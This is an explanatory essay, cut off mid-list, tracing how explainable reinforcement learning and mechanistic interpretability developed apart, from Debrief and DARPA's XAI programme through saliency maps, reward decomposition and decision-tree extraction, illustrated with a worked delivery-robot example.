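# Why explainable reinforcement learning and mechanistic interpretability developed apart

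## Three ways to ask why an agent acted

Explainable reinforcement learning and mechanistic interpretability are research fields that try to make artificial intelligence understandable to people. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to take actions that earn as much reward as possible, and explainable reinforcement learning studies why such agents act as they do. One branch, policy summarization, selects a small sample of an agent's behaviour to show how the agent acts in general. Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of neural networks, the learned programs behind most modern AI, in terms of the computations inside them. Most of its work now concerns language models.

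Researchers from either field could study the same machine, such as a robot that delivers parcels in an office whose floor is a grid of squares. The robot has reached a junction two moves from the right door. A cleaning cart stands against the wall of the corridor ahead, with room to pass. The robot turns left and takes a three-move route instead, and the person waiting at the door wonders why.

A researcher in explainable reinforcement learning would ask why the robot turned left at this junction instead of going straight. The answer might be a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of the input that most affect the network's output, such as the cart. A researcher in policy summarization would ask how the robot behaves around the whole office, and would show the waiting person a few clips. The algorithm HIGHLIGHTS, for example, selects clips from moments when the choice of action matters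 most. A researcher in mechanistic interpretability would ask which computation inside the network produced the turn, and might look for it by activation patching, which replaces an internal number with its value from another run to see whether the robot's move changes.

None of these answers can replace the others. A few clips can show that the robot often avoids corridors without showing that carts are the reason, and a complete account of one turn does not show how often the robot makes such turns.

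### The robot's decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

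The robot's state is the square it occupies and whether a cart is in the corridor. Its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. If the robot enters the corridor when a cart is there, the cart has a 30% chance of rolling into the robot's path on the next move. The reward is −1 for an ordinary move, +10 for a delivery and −10 for a collision. A delivery or a collision ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

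The Markov condition is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on how the state is described: it must include everything about the past that affects the future. If carts only rolled after standing for ten minutes, the robot's state would have to include how long the cart had stood there.

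One run through the process yields a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions with the rewards that follow. The agent's aim is to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, which adds up the rewards after time t:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The same quantity has a shorter form, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁: the next reward plus the discounted return from there on. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

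Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

With no cart in the corridor, going straight takes two steps, with rewards of −1 and then +10, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. With a cart there, the second reward is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, an average of 4, and the Q-value falls to −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. The detour's rewards are −1, −1 and +10 in either case, so its Q-value is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A robot that picks the action with the higher Q-value therefore turns left only when there is a cart in the corridor.

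Even in this small problem, the question of why the robot turned has several correct answers. It turned because of the cart, but also because a collision carries a penalty of 10 and carts roll 30% of the time. If they rolled less than 10% of the time, going straight would be better. The discount factor also matters, because with γ below 0.5 the delayed delivery would lose so much value that the robot should risk the corridor. Milani and colleagues sort explanations along similar lines, into those that identify the state features behind a single action, those that cite the rewards, transitions or training experiences, and those that describe the agent's long-run behaviour.

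Comparing 6.2 with 2.6 is a kind of explanation, and many methods build on it. But a trained agent has only estimates of its Q-values. If training was poor, an explanation that reports these estimates will accurately describe a mistaken calculation.

### Weights and activations

The junction problem would fit in a table with one line per state, but real problems have too many states for that. A floor of ten by ten squares, each either free or blocked, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible layouts, more than 10³⁰. So designers use a neural network that takes in a description of the state and computes a score or a probability for each action.

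The smallest network that could steer the robot at the junction has one input, which is 1 if a cart is present and 0 if not. A single unit multiplies this input by 2. The network multiplies the unit's output by −2.7 and adds 8 to get the value of going straight, and it gives turning left a fixed value of 6.2. With a cart present, the unit outputs 2 and the value of going straight is 8 − 5.4 = 2.6, which is less than 6.2, so the robot turns left. The numbers 2, −2.7, 8 and 6.2 are the network's weights (specialists call the last two biases). Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The unit's output is an activation, which the network recomputes for every input.

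If we leave the cart in place and force the activation to 0, the value of going straight rises to 8 and the robot enters the corridor. This is good evidence that the detour depended on this unit. A second robot, trained only in offices where every corridor had a cart, might have learned to ignore the input and score "straight" at 2.6 every time. The two robots behave the same way next to a cart, but forcing the unit to 0 has no effect on the second one. An observer without access to the network could also tell them apart by removing the cart, if they thought to try it.

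Something close to the second robot exists. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examined an agent that had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. Eleven groups of activations tracked the position of the cheese, and changing one activation out of 32,768 could often send the agent to a different part of the maze.

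Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's weights to a compiled computer program and its activations to the program's memory while it runs. The comparison supports an argument for looking inside. Nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs one at a time, because the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. One can retreat to toy networks, or study what happens close to a single input, which is roughly what a saliency map does. But the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input, just as a program's code is, and someone who could read them would not need to enumerate the inputs at all. (Policy summarization meets the same explosion by choosing a few situations and leaving the viewer to infer the rest.)

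It is unclear whether anyone can interpret the weights of a large network. Olah expected this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program, and a network's activations aren't labeled with what they represent. Many individual units also respond to several unrelated things. This problem later led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent activations using a few active features out of many.

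### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model that answers one question hardly resembles the robot. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on such answers as a degenerate Markov decision process. The only state is the prompt, the only action is the whole answer, and the run ends after one step with a single score.

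Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a call to one of them. The program runs the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer text back to the model, which writes its next call. The loop stops when the task is finished or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

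Suppose an agent has to repair software that fails a test. In successive tool calls, it opens a file, changes a line, and runs the test again. The test result determines what it should do next. Each action changes the situation that the model faces afterwards, so the agent is a sequential decision-maker in the same sense as the robot. The log of its messages, tool calls and results is called its trace. The comparison below follows Zhang and colleagues for the two kinds of language model.

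| | Delivery robot | Language model answering once | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Its square, and whether a cart is present | The prompt | Files, web pages and other surroundings, visible only in part |
| Action | One move | The whole answer | Text or a tool call |
| Transition | A new square; the cart may roll | The run ends | The surroundings change, not always predictably |
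| Reward in training | −1, +10 or −10 | One score for the answer | A score for finishing the task, sometimes with smaller ones on the way |

An agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory. An agent repairing software, for example, may have opened three files out of a thousand, so its latest observation is a poor guide to the true state. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the agent's policy as aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ), where xₜ is the current observation and hₜ is what the agent retains from earlier steps. Much of hₜ is text that the program keeps feeding back to the model. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, but this text keeps growing, so a sentence added at step 3 can change the action at step 40. Language-model agents also normally produce text without Q-values, the numbers that many explanations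 of game-playing agents start from.

### Local or global, built in or added

Explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. A local explanation, such as a saliency map, covers one decision, like why a robot turned left at a junction. A global explanation, such as a policy summary, describes the policy as a whole, for example by stating that the robot avoids corridors with carts in them.

A trajectory falls between a single action and a whole policy, and few researchers have tried to explain it. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain an action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. Someone who wants to know how an agent's run went wrong therefore has little research to draw on. Saulières guesses that the field took its habits from research on classifiers, systems that assign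 a label to an input, where there is a single decision or a whole model to explain but no sequence.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. Some models are interpretable by construction, or "intrinsically". If the robot's policy were the written rule "turn left if there is a cart, otherwise go straight", the rule would explain the robot's actions. *TREX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining agents that pursue several objectives, lists decision trees and short programs as the usual forms of such models. The alternative is to train an opaque network for performance and explain it afterwards, which the literature calls "post-hoc" explanation.

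A common way to explain a trained network is to train a decision tree to imitate it. Milani and colleagues point out that this explains the imitation, while the original network still makes the decisions. The tree also learns only from states that came up while the network was running. If a cart was present in all of those states, the tree may reduce to "always turn left", which matches every example but misdescribes the robot.

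Mechanistic interpretability mostly explains networks after training, so it belongs with the added explanations. It is harder to place on the scale from local to global. Tracing how one input led to one turn is local, but the network uses the same weights for every input, so a researcher who understands them has also learned something about cases not yet tried. Researchers still have to test how far each finding carries over.

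### The historical puzzle

An agent trained by deep reinforcement learning is both a policy and a neural network, so both fields had reason to study it. Yet Saulières, after reviewing more than 250 papers, listed neighbouring fields that deserve more attention from explainable reinforcement learning, and the list included explainable planning, model checking and causal reinforcement learning but not mechanistic interpretability. On the other side, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, found relatively little interpretability research on robotics compared with vision and language. In 2026, Aghzal and colleagues still described the use of mechanistic methods on language-model agents as limited. The separation was never complete. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025),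 which analyses the internal workings of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, cites earlier work of this kind on mazes, Othello and chess. Why did researchers who had such closely related questions, and sometimes studied the same kind of agent, build separate communities with their own methods and standards of proof, and did either side lose anything by it?

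## From simulated soldiers to DARPA's programme, 1994 to 2021

One of the early uses of the phrase "explainable AI" was for soldiers in a computer game. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) gave the name "Explainable AI (XAI)" to a feature that let army officers question simulated troops. The feature drew on Debrief, a program from ten years earlier that explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. When DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on explainable AI in 2016, it cited both systems as forerunners. People now mostly associate the phrase with classifiers, such as systems that label images or score loan applications.

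### Debrief and the simulated pilot

In the early 1990s the US military wanted computer-controlled aircraft that behaved as human pilots would, for use in training and in testing tactics. Checking that they did required more than watching them, because a pilot's actions depend on how the pilot assesses the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) introduced Debrief, which let one such agent, TacAir-Soar, answer questions after a mission, as human pilots do.

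TacAir-Soar was a set of if-then rules that worked on a store of attributes and their values, such as whether another aircraft was hostile. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run. Earlier explanation programs had shown users a list of the rules that fired, but this gave too much detail about the program and too little about the reasons behind it, so Debrief experimented on the agent instead.

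During a mission, Debrief recorded each of the agent's decisions and the attribute values that had changed since the previous one. Afterwards, the user picked a line from a summary of the mission, such as "I started using my weapons", and asked for the reason. Debrief used its records to rebuild the agent's state at that decision, then disconnected the agent's rules from the flight simulator and ran them on the rebuilt state to check that the agent still chose to use weapons. Next, it removed one attribute from that state and ran the rules again. If the agent now chose a different action, the attribute had mattered. If the attribute was complex, such as the other aircraft, Debrief went on to remove that object's own attributes one at a time.

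Debrief needed seven of these altered runs to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered, including that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief could also name an action the agent might have taken in a slightly different situation, in this case flying closer. It saved its results as new rules, so explaining a similar decision later took fewer runs.

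Debrief's test follows the same logic as forcing the delivery robot's single unit to 0, but it was easier to carry out because programmers had named every attribute. Debrief could miss cases in which the agent acted because something was absent, unless the programmers had stored an explicit value for "unknown". Removing one attribute at a time also misses reasons when either of two facts would have been enough for the decision, because removing just one changes nothing.

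Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief during its development and found its explanations very helpful for checking the agent. They often wanted to know why the agent believed what it reported, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. This feedback did not include a comparison with pilots who had no explanations.

Debrief ran inside the agent. Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) objected in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that this tied Debrief to one kind of agent and slowed that agent down. They moved explanation into a separate program that reconstructed the agent's situation from outside and could work with many kinds of agent. They accepted that this put the program a step away from the agent's internals.

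### Questions for a platoon

Full Spectrum Command, the game that van Lent and colleagues described, put the player in the role of an infantry captain in charge of about 120 simulated soldiers. If the player ordered a platoon to clear a building in the game's town, the software divided the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, then into clearing each floor and each room. Because so many steps separated an order from a soldier's movements, players could feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes. The designers added the XAI feature to show players how their orders led to the soldiers' actions.

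During a mission, the game logged every shot and every new or changed unit or task. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. The captain then went through an after-action review, the army's routine for working out what happened, why, and how to do better. The software searched the log for nine types of key event and marked them on a timeline. Six were the killing or wounding of a friendly soldier, an enemy or a civilian. The other three were a unit's first contact with the enemy and the start and completion of a platoon's task. The captain could jump to any mark and replay the battle from there. HIGHLIGHTS later also selected key moments, but this software used fixed rules to do so.

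The captain could also click on a soldier during the replay and choose one of five questions about the soldier's platoon: what its mission was, how far the mission had got, how the platoon was organized, how many soldiers it had and how much ammunition was left. The software answered by filling in a prepared sentence with details from the log. It might give the 2nd platoon's mission as clearing a building in two steps, and list the steps.

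None of the five questions begins with "why". Unlike Debrief, the system did not rerun decisions under altered conditions. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that a captain could not find out why the platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault, because the software followed fixed steps and contained no reason for their order. The designers hoped to replace these steps with a planner that would derive tactics from basic principles, so that the derivation could serve as the explanation.

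Early versions also answered questions about squads and four-soldier fire teams. The designers removed these answers, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match army doctrine. People could not see this mismatch just by watching the soldiers. The explanations had therefore worked as a check on the software, but the army was using the game to teach doctrine.

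It is unclear whether the remaining explanations helped anyone. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers rated its training value as high, but the results included nothing about the XAI feature. The designers were still planning a separate evaluation.

### Reasons from a known decision process

A few years later, other researchers studied Markov decision processes in which the designers had written down the states, probabilities and rewards, so a computer could calculate the best policy. In these processes, the reasons for an action exist as numbers.

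Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues worked on a program that trains power-plant operators for emergencies (*Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, 2008). When they asked an expert to explain the recommended actions, every explanation started from the variable that mattered most at that moment, such as the amount of electricity the plant was generating. They proposed two rules for finding this variable automatically. Both change one variable and keep the others fixed. The first measures how much the state's value changes, and the second counts how often the recommended action changes. At the delivery robot's junction, removing the cart raises the state's value from 6.2 to 8 and switches the action from left to straight, so the cart counts as relevant under both rules.

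In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, the same group used the second rule to break ties in the first, and the combined method matched the expert's choice in all 10 test cases. This is evidence that the method finds what an expert would mention, but not that trainees learn from its explanations. In the group's earlier experiment with 10 users, trainees who received explanations did better than those who didn't, but an expert had written those explanations by hand.

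Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, looked for the shortest explanation that still proves an action to be the best one. They wrote the value of an action as a sum over the situations it leads to:

V = Σ λ(s) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the reward in situation s, and λ(s) is the expected number of times the agent will be in it, with later visits counting for less. Each product in the sum can become one line of the explanation. Their algorithm adds lines, the most useful first, until the total would exceed the Q-value of every other action even if every situation left out carried the worst possible reward.

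The robot's detour has two such terms. The delivery contributes 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the two ordinary moves contribute 1.9 × −1 = −1.9. Mentioning only the delivery would not be sufficient. If the moves carried the worst reward of −10, the total would be 8.1 − 19 = −10.9, which is less than the 2.6 for going straight. The explanation has to include the ordinary moves too, and this lets the user rule out a hidden collision on the detour. (When a reward had several components, Khan and colleagues kept them apart, as reward decomposition later did for agents that use neural networks.)

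Khan and colleagues tested the method on a program that recommends university courses and on one that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. One or two lines were enough to explain every course recommendation they tried, and the handwashing program never needed more than six of a possible 19. They then showed course recommendations to 37 students, who understood the explanation without further information in 59% of cases. The students at first disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. Most of the remaining disagreements were about something the program did not take into account, such as the students' interests or career plans. A proof of this kind shows only that an action is best according to the model, and the model may leave out what the user cares about.

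These methods need variables with meaningful names, and Khan and colleagues' calculation also needs the probability of each outcome. An agent that learns to play a video game from screen pixels usually has neither.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA saw this loss as partly a result of AI's success. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), said that early systems had reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, but were expensive to build and failed in complex real-world settings. Systems that learned from data worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA wanted new techniques to make these systems understandable without giving up much performance.

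The programme began in May 2017 and was due to run for four years. It had two challenge areas, and each combined a type of machine learning with a military need. In data analytics, a system would learn to classify events in video and other media, and an intelligence analyst would decide which of its recommendations to pursue. In autonomy, a simulated system such as a drone would learn by reinforcement learning to carry out missions. David Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, told prospective applicants that this system would explain its behaviour in an after-action review, and that an operator would then decide which future tasks to give it. This setting resembled that of Full Spectrum Command, but with a learned policy instead of hand-written tactics. Researchers later adapted the after-action review into a procedure for assessing AI agents.

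Agents that act over time were therefore a central part of the programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes 11 development teams, of which three worked only on autonomy, five only on data analytics and three on both. The team at Carnegie Mellon University set out to create explainable reinforcement learning as a new discipline.

Several teams also looked inside neural networks. A team led by Oregon State University trained a second network to describe an agent's decision network using a small set of features that human experts could then label. Sparse autoencoders later served a similar purpose for language models. A team led by the company Charles River Analytics searched a network's internal representations for concepts that a user would recognize, then included or removed these concepts to see their effect. Debrief had tested attributes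 in the same way, but these researchers first had to find them. In a system that answers questions about images, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. This work is evidence against the simple explanation that the two fields developed apart because people who explained agents had no interest in the insides of networks.

The programme differed more clearly from later mechanistic interpretability in how it judged explanations. DARPA wanted them to serve end users, who depend on a system but usually did not build it. Gunning and Aha acknowledged that an automatic measure would be convenient, but held that a system's effectiveness "must be assessed according to how its explanations aid human users". DARPA expected each team to include a machine-learning group and a human-computer interaction group, and to receive roughly $800,000 to $2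 million a year. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed the psychology of explanation and worked out how to measure whether explanations succeed. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator. It and DARPA had both helped to fund Debrief in the 1990s.

The evaluation plan had people perform a task with a system that gave full, partial or no explanations, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. Researchers would measure users' satisfaction and task performance, whether they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and whether they trusted it when they should. The psychologists had good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which came out of their work, warned that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. It discussed ways to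 bring out a user's mental model, the user's own picture of how the system works, such as having the user draw a diagram and comparing it with an expert's.

This framework had no separate measure of faithfulness. The prediction task tests it indirectly, since someone who believes a false explanation should eventually make false predictions, but users in an experiment may see too few cases for that to happen. DARPA was also willing to fund explanations that were only loosely connected to the network. Its call mentioned story generation as a way to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Another strategy it suggested was to experiment on a system from outside and infer a simpler model of it. Its example was the method now known as LIME, which slightly alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still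 criticizes LIME for blurring the line between correlation and causation.

### Brittle agents and false mental models

The Charles River team had planned to explain agents that play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, and StarCraft II, a strategy game. Druce and colleagues (2021) reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that, by the end of the programme, the team had learned that causal models of an agent allowed rich explanations. However, these explanations were often hard to present well, and each had to fit its particular scenario closely.

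Another difficulty was that participants in the StarCraft II study formed badly mistaken ideas of how the AI worked. Druce and colleagues found that such ideas are often hard to dislodge. These findings support DARPA's decision to test explanations on users, because a developer who checked only the explanation would not have noticed how people interpreted it. They also make users' approval weak evidence that an explanation is true, since people can be satisfied with an account they invented themselves.

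Druce and colleagues also concluded that many high-scoring reinforcement-learning agents are extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. Their Amidar agent had memorized its moves. Such an agent may make the same turn whether or not an enemy is ahead, like the delivery robot that ignored the cart. A user study could easily miss this, because the agent looks competent until somebody changes the game.

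## Explaining single decisions of deep reinforcement-learning agents, 2016 to 2022

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced networks that play Atari games directly from the screen. Most successful earlier agents of this kind relied on hand-designed features. Mnih and colleagues gave their network only the last four screens, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The network computed a Q-value for each move the game allowed, and training moved each Q-value towards the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q-value on the next screen. The same design learned seven games, beating all earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. By 2015 the approach covered 49 games (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

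The agents behind this success lacked the named variables on which earlier explanations had relied. Four such screens contain 28,224 brightness values, and no single value represents an enemy or a wall. The agents had Q-values, but a single total such as 6.2 does not show whether an action is safe, fast or both.

### Blurring the screen

One response was to ask which parts of the screen mattered. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, marked each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would alter the network's value estimates. Specialists call the result a Jacobian saliency map. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps generally poor, partly because the change with the greatest effect may produce an image that could never occur in the game. They blurred a small patch of the screen instead, which might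 leave the network less certain where the ball is, and measured how far the output moved:

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖πᵤ(I₁:ₜ) − πᵤ(I′₁:ₜ)‖²

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of screens up to time t, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the latest screen blurred around pixel (i, j). The term πᵤ stands for the network's raw scores for the possible actions, before it converts them into probabilities. The formula squares the change in each score, adds the squares and halves the sum. Suppose the delivery robot steered by camera and scored turning left at 3 and going straight at 1. If blurring the cart changed both scores to 2, the cart's saliency would be ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Repeating the calculation at points five pixels apart produces the whole map. The Atari agents also estimated future reward, and Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate map for that estimate.

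Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But while the agent was setting up the shot, the maps marked little besides its own paddle and left out the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable game with a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that weak agents were not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the game gave no penalty for being caught.

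Nobody knew the right answer in these cases, so the team built a test case where they knew it. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert agent's next move, and trained some agents to copy the expert with these hints. Other agents had random pixels in the same place. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps were clearly different.

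Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share of students who thought the agent with random pixels had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% without saliency maps to 58.1% with them. All the students watched the videos without maps first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Still, about two-thirds correctly named the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information.

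The hint experiment is good evidence that a map can show an input that an agent depends on. The account of the Pong agent goes further, because the strategy it describes is inferred from the pattern of marked pixels.

### Testing claims about saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such inferences. They found 11 papers that used saliency maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test the explanation. Some were probably untestable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

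Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for these claims. Each claim names the salient concept, what the agent has supposedly learned to represent, and the resulting behaviour. A researcher can then change the concept in the game and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour respond as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues did this in Toybox, a version of the Atari games that lets an experimenter set the score or the position of any object. Moving an object in Toybox creates an ordinary screen from a different situation, unlike blurring a patch, which creates a screen that the game would never produce.

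Atrey, Clary and Jensen trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and drew three types of map: Jacobian maps, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps. To make an object map, they hid a whole object, such as an enemy, and measured how the network's output changed.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues tested the popular explanation that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If that were true in general, a tunnel should be about as salient anywhere in the wall. Instead, the tunnel's saliency weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

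In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent may have been using it to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, varied it at random, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, to differing degrees, so the score did affect its play. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (between 0.04 and 0.27), so someone looking at the maps could not have told which changes would hurt the agent most.

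The last claim was that the Amidar agent avoids enemies by picking out nearby ones. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had little or no relation to its saliency. Moving enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on their saliency. Both tests gave similar results with all three types of saliency map.

The maps may still have correctly shown which pixels mattered to the network. An agent that had only ever dug tunnels on one side might respond only to that side, and a map that changed when the tunnel moved would then be accurate. The mistake would be to infer a general concept such as "tunnel" from bright pixels. Atrey and colleagues also trained their own agents, so their results did not refute the claims that the 11 papers made about other agents. They recommended using saliency maps to generate hypotheses that still need testing by experiment.

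*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games to test whether the maps are right about the pixels. One of its checks, taken from image-recognition research, replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The map should change considerably, since this removes what the network learned. The blur maps changed relatively little when the output layer lost its weights, although this layer has the most direct influence on the decision.

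Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the formula, which counts changes in the scores of all actions. Suppose the robot could also reverse, and blurring a poster on the wall raised the score for reversing from −5 to −2 without changing the other two scores. The poster's saliency would be ½ × 3² = 4.5, more than four times the cart's, though the robot would still almost certainly turn left. When Huber and colleagues measured only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the learned weights.

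As a second check, they hid the whole screen and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map was good, this should quickly restore the network's original output. No method did well on every version of this test, and on some versions randomly generated maps beat most or all of the real ones. One difficulty is that a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than another. Some methods were better at capturing the first part and others the second, so a user has to decide which one needs explaining.

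### Splitting the Q-value

A saliency map also leaves out what the agent expects to gain or lose. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by having the designer sort the rewards into meaningful types before training. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

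The delivery robot has three types of reward, for ordinary moves, deliveries and collisions. With a cart in the corridor, the Q-value of going straight includes 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3 for a possible delivery and 0.9 × 0.3 × −10 = −2.7 for a possible collision. The two actions compare as follows.

| Reward type | Turn left | Go straight | Advantage of turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | −1.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
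| Delivery | 8.1 | 6.3 | +1.8 |
| Collision | 0 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| Total | 6.2 | 2.6 | +3.6 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues displayed the differences in the last column as bars. If there are many types, the user can ask for a shorter list. The program then adds up the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that of all the disadvantages. For the robot, avoiding a collision is an advantage of 2.7 and the extra move is a disadvantage of 0.9, so one advantage is enough. The explanation is that the robot turned left to avoid a collision, even though this took an extra move. Khan and colleagues had assumed the worst case for anything an explanation left out. Juozapaitis and colleagues' explanations are shorter because they use the losses the agent predicts.

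The separate Q-values must all describe the same future behaviour. An earlier training method calculated each one as if the agent would later pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-values for gold revealed the cause. They predicted extra gold for every action that kept the run going, and taking the treasure would have ended it. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead calculated all the separate Q-values as if the agent would later choose the action with the highest total. They proved that the values then become correct with enough training, at least in problems small enough to store them in a table.

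The method also showed that an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft safely relied almost entirely on "shaping" rewards when making decisions. These are extra rewards that guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. Surprisingly, the penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground, and a person watching the landings would have had no reason to suspect this.

The DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University had by now produced both blur maps and reward bars. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars on 124 people who had not studied AI. In a simple strategy game, the agent had to choose which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw the outcome with saliency maps, another with reward bars, a third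 with both and a control group with neither. Afterwards, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions.

Only the combination of maps and bars produced significantly better descriptions than the control (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also pooled the two groups that had seen reward bars, and these participants did better than the rest (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). Each pool included the people who had seen both, so neither comparison isolates one kind of explanation. The grading may also have favoured the bars, which are predictions of score, because one of the four main points that earned marks was that the agent tries to maximize its score.

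The explanations were less useful for predicting the agent. No type of explanation helped at every decision, and at three of the 14 decisions the participants who had both maps and bars did worst and the control group did best. Using both also added more time than the combined increases from using each alone. Some participants found the amount of information confusing.

Even so, the bars helped eight participants find a flaw that no participant without the bars mentioned. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had learned its Q-values while making occasional random moves, some of which hit allies. It stopped making random moves after training, but its Q-values still included the penalties expected from them.

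### A decision tree in place of the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies that a computer could prove safe. Such proofs are usually impractical for deep networks but much easier for decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, copies a network's policy into a tree:

1. Let the network play, and record its choice in each state.
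2. Train a tree on a sample of these records, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
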